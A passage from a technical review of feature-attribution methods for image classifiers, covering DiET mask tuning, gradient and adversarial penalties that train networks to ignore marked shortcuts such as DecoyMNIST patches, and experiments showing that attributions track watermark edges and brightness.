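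| 90% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| 98% | 73.8% | 69.1% |
| 99% | 23.4% | 28.8% |

### Masks that carry the label

As in the remove-and-retrain tests, a model can learn to predict the label from the mask itself. On the three-pixel images, suppose the masks keep only $s$ in positive images and nothing in negative ones. If the model learns to output 0 for an all-grey image, both masks preserve its outputs. These masks keep half a pixel on average, whereas the true masks keep one, so the combined loss is lower for the wrong masks.

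In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this problem in methods that jointly train one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. One such method, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel contains far too little of a digit for that, but the selecting network had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution for such methods selects at most one feature. The five-pixel masks on MNIST may have a similar explanation.

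Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, present DiET as an alternative to these methods because an algorithm, not a network, produces its masks. The incentive remains, however, because the masks still depend on the model's output for the full image and the model still trains on the masked images. Starting with masks from the original model, which has not learned any code, probably gives some protection, but the experiments have to show whether a code develops later.

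### Overlap with the true masks

All the classifiers are ResNet18s that had first learned from ImageNet, and all reach at least 96% accuracy. During tuning, the fill is one uniform colour per image, drawn from a normal distribution around the dataset's mean colour. Bhalla and colleagues used three datasets:

- Hard MNIST places a digit at random on a coloured background, along with smaller digits and patches of noise. Only the large digit counts as signal.
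- The chest X-rays show normal lungs or pneumonia. Each normal image has a small, barely perceptible patch of noise at a random place, and the patch counts as the signal.
- The faces come from CelebA, and the classes are dark, blonde and grey hair. Dark hair goes together with glasses, a deliberate shortcut. The true masks are unknown.

To check that the X-ray classifier used the patch, they moved it to the pneumonia images. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

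For an image with $n$ signal pixels, they compared those pixels with the $n$ pixels that an attribution ranks highest. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect attribution scores 1.

| Attribution | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| B-cos network | 0.465 | training did not converge |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
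| GradCAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

FullGrad combines gradients from all layers of a network, and GradCAM uses those from a late layer. The architecture of a B-cos network pushes its weights to align with the input, so that the weights can serve as an explanation.

If $k$ of the $n$ pixels match, the score is $k/(2n-k)$. A score of 0.461 corresponds to finding about 63% of the digit's pixels, and FullGrad's 0.389 to about 56%. The lead is modest, and the scores vary between images by about 0.08 to 0.10. On X-rays the lead is much larger, about 90% against 69%. The block masks suit a compact patch better than the thin strokes of a digit, which may explain some of the difference between the datasets.

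These results make it unlikely that the DiET masks are only a code for the class, since such a code would not need to overlap the digit or the patch. But they do not test the theorem, because the comparison takes the number of pixels from the true mask and uses the mask values before rounding. It therefore shows whether DiET ranks the right pixels highest, not whether the smallest mask is the true one.

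For the pneumonia images, the two must differ. The absence of a patch identifies these images. A classifier that relies only on the patch should also predict pneumonia for a plain image of the mean colour, so the smallest mask for a pneumonia image is empty. But confirming that there is no patch requires seeing every place where one could be. The white-fill problem therefore also occurs in one of the paper's own datasets, and a comparison with the patch cannot reveal it because pneumonia images have no patch.

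### Was the original model fragile?

If fragility under erasure caused the poor attributions, erasing the true distractor should greatly change the original classifiers' predictions. Bhalla and colleagues measured this change by replacing everything outside the true signal with the mean colour and adding up the changes in the class probabilities.

| Model | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
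| Original | 0.107 | 0.0032 |
| Tuned with DiET | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Trained with random masks | 0.167 | 0.0536 |

DiET reduced the change to about a quarter on both datasets. Training on random masks increased the change, which is surprising given the results of the previous section. This may be because independent random masks almost never erase the entire background at once. With 100 background blocks, each erased with probability 1/2, the chance is $2^{-100}$.

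The original classifier's 0.0032 on the X-rays is the more important number. It means that erasing everything except the patch changed the predicted probability by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. This classifier was already robust to the erasure of its distractor, but its input gradient scored 0.017, SmoothGrad 0.045 and GradCAM zero, so fragility under this erasure cannot explain why these methods missed the patch.

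The two can coexist, as in the 10,000-pixel model from the beginning, where 91% of the gradient lies in the background but greying the background barely changes the score. The X-ray classifier may instead be fragile under small worst-case perturbations, but Bhalla and colleagues' table does not measure this.

The B-cos network is a second exception. Its attributions located the digits as well as DiET's did, but it was much less accurate after masking, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that it is not robust to changes in the distractor. So an attribution can find the signal even when the model is not robust to erasure, even if the smallest masks require that robustness.

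DiET also changes two things at once, tuning the model and replacing gradients with an optimised mask. The gain on the X-rays could come mostly from the mask, given how little the original classifier reacted to erasure. The published comparisons don't separate the two effects, because they compare DiET masks for the tuned model with other attributions for the original. Optimising masks for the original model and computing gradients for the tuned one would separate them.

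### Hair, glasses and redundant evidence

On the faces, DiET marked the glasses in the dark-hair class and the hair in the blonde class. In the grey-hair class it marked hair and two unplanned shortcuts, wrinkles and bow ties. The gradient-based methods, except the plain input gradient, also marked the glasses, but they mostly marked the eyes in the other two classes.

Without true masks, Bhalla and colleagues tested the ranking by masking either its lowest or its highest pixels and measuring the tuned model's accuracy.

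| Share masked | Lowest-ranked pixels | Random pixels | Highest-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| 60% | 96.7% | 82.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 58.7% | 33.9% |

The ranking separates pixels that affect the tuned model's predictions from those that do not. The top 20% of pixels are enough for 96% accuracy, and removing them lowers accuracy far more than removing a random 20%.

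Bhalla and colleagues infer that no pixels outside the signal regions carry information about the label. This is hard to reconcile with the last column unless the signal regions are very large. The model is still right 77% of the time without the top 20% of pixels, and its accuracy keeps falling as more are removed, so the pixels removed later must also carry information about the label.

Their definition requires the signal to be sufficient and the remainder to be uninformative. On the faces, a fifth of the image is enough to meet the first requirement, but the signal seems to have to cover more than half of the image to meet the second. This indicates redundant signal, which is natural for hair, since a few strands show the colour as well as the whole head does. The theorem excludes such data, so it gives no reason to expect DiET to mark all of the signal in a face.

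### Testing with the fill used in tuning

DiET's best results against other methods also come from the masking test. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the mean colour on all three datasets, and DiET kept the highest accuracy overall. But DiET had tuned its model to tolerate uniform colours close to the mean, and the competing attributions were tested on models without that training, so the test partly measures the tuning.

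A fairer comparison uses the original model for all attributions, and the DiET masks still generally beat the gradient-based ones. This is better evidence for the masks. It is also evidence against a hidden code, because the original model could not have learned one.

Doing well on masking tests is only weak evidence that an attribution is correct. *AttributionLab* compared eight attribution methods on a network with designed dependencies. Integrated Gradients ranked first in both the insertion and deletion tests, but seventh when attributions were compared with the designed dependencies. LIME ranked first in that comparison and third in both tests. Similarly, DiET and the B-cos network have nearly equal overlap on Hard MNIST but very different results under masking.

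Judging masks with a separate model does not fully solve the problem either. Jethani and colleagues proposed an evaluator trained on random masks, so it cannot learn a particular code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) then built explanations of film reviews that used nothing from the explained model except its predicted labels. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy. High accuracy on the kept features therefore does not prove that the explained model uses them.

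Bhalla and colleagues varied the spread of the fill colours from 0.01 to 2 times the dataset's standard deviation and found similar results, but all of these fills were drawn from normal distributions around the same mean. Replacing the background with that of another image would be a more informative test, because it would show whether the model ignores the distractor or has only learned to ignore plain colours.

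### Whether the tuned model explains the original

The DiET masks describe the tuned model, but Bhalla and colleagues offer them as explanations of the original. Their evidence is that the two models predict the same class for 99.6% of the digits, 100% of the X-rays and 99.5% of the faces. Given only the masked images, the tuned model matches the original's predictions on the full images for 98.7% of the digits, 100% of the X-rays and 97.5% of the faces. The method also worked on models with deliberately altered gradients.

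Two models can agree closely on ordinary images and still use different features. In the earlier data with two duplicate features, $x_1 = x_2 = s$, suppose the original model's score is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Erasing $x_2$ to zero halves the score, so the original depends on both features. DiET looks for smaller masks, so it may keep only $x_1$ and train the model until erasing $x_2$ no longer changes the score. The tuned model could become $f(x) = x_1$, which agrees with the original on every input that can occur, but its mask would omit $x_2$, which the original also uses.

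The same error could occur with the faces. If the original classifier uses both the hair and the glasses to recognise dark hair, tuning may leave a mask that shows only the glasses. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that the original classifier does not use the hair.

The tuned model is also meant to differ from the original on erased images, and the attribution measures the effect of erasure. For the fragile three-pixel model, tuning would remove the reaction to grey, so the new mask would keep only $s$ and hide this fault in the original model.

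On the X-rays, the explanation fits the original model, because moving the patch reversed that model's predictions. The experiment used neither the tuned model nor its mask, and it was possible only because the researchers had added the patch themselves. For other models, one would have to compare the original and tuned versions on altered images, for example by changing one feature at a time.

As with retraining on random masks, the objection no longer applies if people deploy the tuned model instead of the original. The agreement figures suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly on these datasets. Tuning requires access to the model's weights and to suitable images, which an outside auditor often lacks.

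### Larger models and later work

The DiET experiments used three datasets with two to ten classes and one small architecture, so they provide little evidence of how the method would behave at a larger scale. The closest evidence comes from Bassan and colleagues, whose networks also learn to preserve their predictions on masked images. Accuracy suffered more on harder tasks. Their MNIST network gained 0.15% under worst-case fills, while a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 lost 1.96% and a ResNet50 on ImageNet lost 4.7%. The ImageNet masks kept 0.46% of the pixels and preserved the prediction for 81% of the images under attack. This test is easier than erasure because the attacks could change each of the other pixels only slightly, which left most of the picture visible.

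No independent replication of DiET seems to have appeared. Madsen and colleagues name two open problems for this family of methods. Researchers must formalise faithfulness correctly before they can train for it, and they must ensure that explanations stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs. Lakkaraju co-authored both this paper and the DiET paper, so the criticism is not independent.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) changes the attribution rule and leaves the model alone. It replaces the Shapley value with the least core, another rule from game theory, which as far as possible gives every group of patches at least the score that the group achieves alone. In a photograph of a stove, the Shapley value gave the fire a total attribution of 3.60, and the least core gave it 0.85. But the network's response to the fire is the same under both rules, whereas DiET is meant to change that response.

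## Decoy patches: training a model to ignore features marked as irrelevant

The patch of noise planted in the chest X-rays counted as signal because it predicted the label, but a hospital would want its classifier to ignore the patch. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but that people consider irrelevant to the task is a shortcut. Because shortcuts count as signal, robustness to distractors does not stop a model from using them. A person has to mark the shortcut as irrelevant, and training has to use those marks.

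*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced DecoyMNIST to test whether a model can be trained to ignore features marked as irrelevant. Each image of a handwritten digit has a grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a random corner. In training images of the digit $y$, the patch has the shade $255 - 25y$, which is white for 0 and nearly black for 9. In test images the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. On ordinary MNIST, the same network reached 98% in training and 96% in testing.

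Input gradients and LIME both revealed the problem by highlighting the patch on a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3. These attributions were faithful to the model and discriminative, so a better attribution method would not have helped.

### Penalising the gradient on marked features

Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_n \ell_n \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

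Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature $d$ of that image as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The $\hat y_{nk}$ are the predicted class probabilities, and the last term is weight decay. Penalising the gradient of the log probabilities worked best in practice. One likely reason is that a confident network's probabilities hardly change even if its scores depend strongly on the patch.

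Test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST when every patch was marked. Validation images usually contain the same shortcut, so they can't be used to choose the best value of the strength $\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

Marking every image may be unnecessary. On artificial images that either of two rules could classify correctly, marking about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) made a network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty marked examples were enough when every training batch included some of them.

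Ross and colleagues also tried training without human marks. They trained a network, automatically marked the features with the largest gradients, and trained a second network to avoid them. On DecoyMNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. But the procedure has no information about which features people consider relevant. If the first network had used the digit, the second would have learned to avoid it, so a person still has to choose between the networks.

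### A zero gradient at every training image

The penalty applies only at the training images, which leaves a gap. Let $t = (255 - \text{shade})/250$, so that the patch for digit $y$ has $t = y/10$, and suppose a network's output depends on the patch as follows:

$$f(t) = 10t - \frac{\sin(20\pi t)}{2\pi}, \qquad f'(t) = 10 - 10\cos(20\pi t)$$

At the training shades $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, the function returns the digit exactly and its derivative is zero. Moving $t$ from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the output from 3 to 4, and the slope halfway between them is 20. A network that computed this function would rely entirely on the patch without incurring any penalty.

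The gradient map of this network would also be blank on the patch for every training image. Once training has penalised an attribution, that attribution is no longer good evidence of what the network uses. Accuracy on images with random patches is much better evidence, and it shows that the networks of Ross and colleagues had stopped relying on the patch.

Staircases require sharply curved functions, which weight decay discourages by smoothing the network. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that the gradient penalty depends on this smoothing. They trained a small network on points in a plane and marked the vertical coordinate as irrelevant. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at the training points but curved between them. Adding strong weight decay straightened it. But weight decay also smooths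 the network's response to the relevant features.

### Perturbing the marked features

Heo and colleagues instead require the prediction to stay correct when the marked features change:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big) \Big\}$$

The mask $m_n$ is 1 on marked features, so this is adversarial training in which the adversary can change only those features. The budget $\kappa$ must be large enough to turn one class's patch into another's. In the staircase example, a budget of 0.04 in units of $t$ leaves room for a step between neighbouring shades. The ranges of neighbouring digits meet at 0.05, but the ranges of 0 and 9 don't meet until 0.45.

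Heo and colleagues approximate the inner maximum in three ways:

- They average the loss over random noise.
- They search for the worst perturbation by gradient steps, as in ordinary adversarial training.
- They use interval bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network and computes a range that must contain every output. For example, if $t$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, a unit that computes $\max(0, 2t-1)$ outputs between 0 and 0.6. The ranges are often too wide. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the method bounds $t - t$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

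Random noise is the weakest option. In a linear model with squared error, training with noise amounts to penalizing squared weights, as in the two-channel example, so here it is equivalent to the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues consider a model in which $D$ marked features all equal the label and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with noise of variance 1 on the marked features gives each of them a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant feature a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $D = 100$ and $K = 10$, the marked features together get 91% of the weight, because their noise averages out and the model can still rely on them.

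The experiments used three datasets. One is a harder version of DecoyMNIST in which the decoy fills half of the image. The others are photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves and the ISIC photographs of skin lesions. The marks cover the background in the leaf photographs and the coloured patches beside half of the benign lesions in the ISIC photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the percent accuracy on the class or subgroup where the network does worst.

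| Training | Half-image decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The budget affected accuracy in the way the staircase example suggests. On the half-image decoys, average accuracy with the worst-case search alone rose from 19% at a budget of 0.1 to 63% at 1 and 75% at 2.

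Combining the two methods made the biggest difference on these decoys, perhaps because they affect the gradients differently. With the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy was only 0.002, but that was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had weakened the response to both. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, but that was only 5% of the gradient on the digit.

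Removing a shortcut can make a model less accurate on some inputs. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 63%. A network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer catches more cancers, although for the wrong reason. The combined method reduced accuracy on cancers less, reaching 70% on both groups.

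None of these methods fully removed the reliance on the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with the mean colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99% to 62% for models trained with the worst-case search, and from 99% to 82% for models trained with interval bounds. These figures varied by about 17 points between runs, so the comparison between the two methods is uncertain.

### Keeping the gradient small in a whole region

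Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to the gradient penalty but apply it to a region around each training image:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

This closes the gap in the staircase example, because the slope reaches 20 at a distance of 0.05 from the training shades.

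They claim that if the gradient on the marked features is at most $\delta$ throughout the region, then changing those features by up to $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$. Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies small second derivatives, which is false. For example, the function $0.001\sin(100t)$ has slopes of at most 0.1 but second derivatives of up to 10. The claim is still correct, because the mean value theorem gives a stronger bound of $\delta\epsilon$, the largest slope times the distance.

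Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum by random sampling, by an adversarial search or by interval bounds on the gradient. Their formulas for these variants penalise how much the gradient changes within the region rather than its size. Taken literally, they would not penalise $f(t) = 10t$, which depends on the patch everywhere but has a constant slope. The formulas therefore probably omit a term.

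They tested the method on six datasets: DecoyMNIST, ISIC, the plant leaves, skin images with a coloured decoy patch (DecoyDERM), film reviews (DecoyIMDB) and Salient ImageNet. In the DecoyIMDB training set, "spielberg" precedes every positive review and "jonah" every negative one, while the test reviews contain one of the two words at random. They used a different measure for Salient ImageNet. The table again gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

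| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | DecoyIMDB | ISIC | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Interval bounds on the output, and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Region penalty, random sampling | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Region penalty, adversarial search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
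| Region penalty, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The region penalty with interval bounds clearly beat the older methods on DecoyMNIST. On ISIC, it led the best older method by only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9, so the two are indistinguishable. Interval bounds also scale badly. The method's accuracy on DecoyMNIST dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added layers, and they report no results with interval bounds for the larger pretrained networks.

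They also measured the gradient's fragility, which is the average width of the interval that must contain the gradient when the marked features change. The next table shows the fragility on marked features divided by the fragility on the other features, so lower is better.

| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | ISIC | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
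| Interval bounds on the output, and gradient penalty | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Region penalty, interval bounds | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The improvement on the first two datasets is large, but the measure uses the same interval bounds that this method minimises during training. On the plant leaves, the method had the best worst-group accuracy but did not improve the ratio. Fragility also cannot show whether a network ignores the patch, since $f(t) = 10t$ has a fragility of zero even though it depends on $t$.

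### Missing and inaccurate marks

People who mark images will miss some shortcuts and mark others inaccurately. Ghitu and colleagues first tested the effect of missing marks by removing them from part of the training data. On DecoyMNIST, the region penalty with interval bounds kept its worst-group accuracy until no marks were left. Worst-group accuracy fell quickly with the ordinary gradient penalty and with interval bounds on the output.

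That comparison also varied weight decay, which Ghitu and colleagues reduced in proportion to the share of marks. When they held it fixed, the number of marks hardly affected the results of any method that used weight decay. But changing the strength of weight decay quickly lowered the accuracy of the older methods. This supports Heo and colleagues' argument that much of the gradient penalty's success comes from smoothing. The region penalty with interval bounds used no weight decay on DecoyMNIST.

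Ghitu and colleagues then distorted the marks in four ways:

| Change to the mark | Effect on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Enlarged | most harmful |
| Shifted, still partly over the patch | harmful, especially on DecoyDERM, where the marks are large |
| Moved far from the patch | also harmful, especially on DecoyDERM |
| Shrunk | minimal |

An enlarged mark covers part of the digit or lesion, so training suppresses relevant features as well. The result for shrunken marks is more surprising, because the pixels left unmarked still have the patch's shade and a network could use them to predict the label. Accurate marks in other images may have covered the same pixels. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that people should prioritize the quality of marks over their quantity.

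Even accurate marks cover only the shortcuts someone has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, suppressing one can make a model rely more on the others.

### Does general robustness remove shortcuts?

Ordinary adversarial training needs no marks, so it would be convenient if it also removed shortcuts. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, measured how much image classifiers depend on the object and on the background. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. They then added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background and computed the relative foreground sensitivity:

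$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. Accuracies of 90% and 70% give 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, while 60% and 40% give 0.2/1 = 0.2. A higher value means the classifier depends more on the object.

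Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group tested, much lower than those of standard ResNets. The attack budget used in training made little difference. The result surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to adversarial vulnerability. Adversarially trained ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the background was grey, although missingness bias may explain part of that loss.

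Moayeri and colleagues compared GradCAM maps with the outlines of the objects and found similar overlap for all types of network. The maps alone therefore did not show that the robust networks depended more on the background.

Backgrounds in photographs are often informative, so this finding does not refute the claim that robust models ignore distractors. The maps with the poorest overlap showed networks using water to recognise ships and twigs to recognise birds. The noise test cannot distinguish informative backgrounds from uninformative ones.

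The earlier example with a hundred weak features shows how adversarial training can increase reliance on a shortcut. If the strong feature is the background and the weak ones are details of the object, the robust classifier uses only the background. If the background then becomes random after training, the robust classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the best ordinary classifier's accuracy falls only from 99% to 95%.

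The opposite can happen when the shortcut is easy to perturb. In DecoyMNIST, the patches for neighbouring digits differ by only 25 of 255 shades. An adversary who can change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 can make the patches of any two digits up to six apart look the same, so the patch loses most of its predictive value. A patch that was black for one class and white for the other would stay reliable as long as the adversary could change each pixel by less than 0.5. General robustness thus removes shortcuts that small perturbations can reverse, whether or not people consider them relevant.

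By contrast, perturbing only the features marked as irrelevant raised the score. Heo and colleagues tested this on a small subset of Salient ImageNet, in which people had marked relevant and irrelevant regions, using Moayeri and colleagues' formula multiplied by 100. Worst-case search on the irrelevant regions raised the score from 48 to 59, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 65. Ghitu and colleagues raised it from 48 to 69 using the region penalty with adversarial search, with the same 99% accuracy as standard training.

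## Watermarked cats and dogs: attributions that follow visible edges

The claim that robustness makes attributions cleaner assumes that attributions depend mainly on the model. If they mostly follow visible properties of the image, such as brightness and sharp edges, making a model more robust may barely change its attribution maps. Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe (2026) tested this by training networks on data in which a watermark was more or less useful for classification, then comparing their attributions on identical images.

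### One watermark, three training sets

They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, at 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with a line of text, and it covers 1,983 pixels. The three versions of the data differ only in which images carry it:

- In the linked version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark.
- In the random version, half of the images in each class have it.
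- In the clean version, no image has it.

Each version has 6,720 training images, 1,440 validation images and 1,440 test images. Clark and colleagues made five such splits with different random seeds and trained five convolutional networks on each. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, while knowing only whether the watermark is present gives 80% on the linked images.

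The table shows AUROC in percent when the watermark's position varies from image to image.

| Training images | Tested on linked | Tested on random | Tested on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 91.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| Random | 88.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Clean | 83.6 | 85.0 | 89.7 |

The linked network loses 12.5 points when the watermark no longer predicts the class, so it relies on the watermark. The random network performs about equally well on all three test sets. If the watermark pushed this network's scores towards "dog", it would have done better on the linked test images than on the random ones, but it hardly did.

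### Measuring the attribution to the watermark

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average } |a_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average } |a_i| \text{ over the whole image}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$, with absolute values averaged over the three colour channels. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12.1%. If it receives 24% of the total attribution, the RIW is 0.24/0.121 = 1.98. Attribution spread evenly over all pixels gives an RIW of 1.

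They applied five attribution methods with default settings:

- Integrated Gradients, with a black image as the baseline.
- Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input and multiplies by the difference.
- Deconvolution, which resembles a gradient but passes only positive values backwards through each rectified unit.
- Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP-ε divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently.

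They set out four explanations for a high RIW, each with its own prediction.

| Explanation | Networks that should mark the watermark |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: it predicts the class | linked |
| Suppression: the network subtracts it as noise | linked and random |
| Novelty: the network has never seen it | clean |
| Salience: it stands out in the image | all three |

The next table gives the average RIW for cat images with the watermark in a fixed position. Each cell lists the value with the watermark, then without it.

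| Method | Linked network | Random network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38, 1.06 | 1.36, 1.08 | 1.82, 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89, 1.11 | 1.72, 1.03 | 2.44, 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87, 1.10 | 1.70, 1.03 | 2.38, 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97, 1.17 | 1.76, 1.08 | 2.32, 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11, 1.01 | 1.77, 0.99 | 3.18, 1.13 |

Attributions for all three networks highlight the watermark, as expected from its salience. The watermark's presence explains 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW across the networks, depending on the method. The difference in training between the linked and random networks explains only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the five methods can barely distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one.

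That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The 2% to 3% comes from pooling images with and without the watermark, but the link to the class should matter mainly when the watermark is present. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked cat images alone, the link explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. This is still a weak signal for someone who has no second network for comparison.

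Novelty also has some effect. The clean network has the highest RIW under every method, and Clark and colleagues accept that they cannot completely dismiss either novelty or informativeness.

### An edge filter that never sees the network

If salience drives the attributions, a filter that does not use the network should give similar results. Clark and colleagues used the Laplace filter, which adds the brightness of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own. The result is zero in a uniform area but 0.6 for a pixel of brightness 0.2 with three neighbours of 0.2 and one of 0.8, so the filter responds to edges.

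On cat images, the filter's RIW was 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. Integrated Gradients on the random network gave 1.72 and 1.03. Using each pixel's brightness in the raw image as its attribution gave 1.40 and 0.97.

The raw image is the more revealing baseline. If a network's gradient has the same size at every pixel, gradient times input gives each pixel a score proportional to its brightness. The RIW is then 1.40 on watermarked images, even though the network responds no more to the watermark than to anything else. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel value, so brightening an area can raise its score even if the gradient doesn't change.

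To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks on images with inverted colour values, where 1 means black and 0 means white. The inverted images contained the same information, and AUROC stayed about the same. The watermark had low values in these images, but its edges were as sharp as before. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, in all three networks. Integrated Gradients did so in the linked and random networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance, as the edge filter did.

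A single pixel shows how the reversal can happen. If its value is 0.9 and its derivative is 2, its gradient times input is 1.8. In the inverted encoding, its value is 0.1, an equivalent network has a derivative of −2, and the score is −0.2. For Integrated Gradients, inverting the colours amounts to replacing the black baseline with a white one. Both sets of scores can be correct, since one describes the difference from a black image and the other from a white image. Neither set measures how the output would change without the watermark, which is what someone looking for shortcuts wants to know.

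### Making whole images lighter or darker

A second study changed the brightness of entire images. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with colours encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the linked version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the random version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. A baseline version had the same distribution of lightness in every image.

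The linked network's AUROC fell from 97% on images like those it was trained on to 64% on the random version, a much larger drop than with the watermark. Yet the share of attribution on the lightness channel barely differed between the three networks. For every method except Deconvolution, this share rose for lightened images and fell for darkened ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

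This is further evidence that pixel values affect the scores, but it is a weaker test of informativeness than the watermark. The lightness channel also contains the outlines of the animals and vehicles, so even a network that ignores overall brightness needs it to recognise what is in the picture. A large attribution to this channel could therefore be faithful in all three cases.

### Absolute values and a translucent mark

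Taking absolute values hides a difference that should distinguish the linked network from the random one. If ten watermark pixels have attributions of +0.1 each, together they raise the score by 1. If five are +0.1 and five are −0.1, their net effect is zero, but their absolute values still sum to 1. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" should resemble the first case, and one that has learned to cancel the watermark's effect should resemble the second.

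Because the watermark is translucent, its pixels also show part of the photograph. A network may use those pixels to detect a cat's ears even if adding the watermark doesn't change its output. Its gradient at those pixels would be nonzero, but would have to cancel along the one direction in which the watermark changes them. RIW cannot detect this kind of insensitivity to the watermark.

Integrated Gradients could measure the watermark's effect on the output directly if the baseline were the same photograph without the watermark. All scores outside the watermark would then be zero, and the signed scores inside it would add up to the change in output that the watermark causes.

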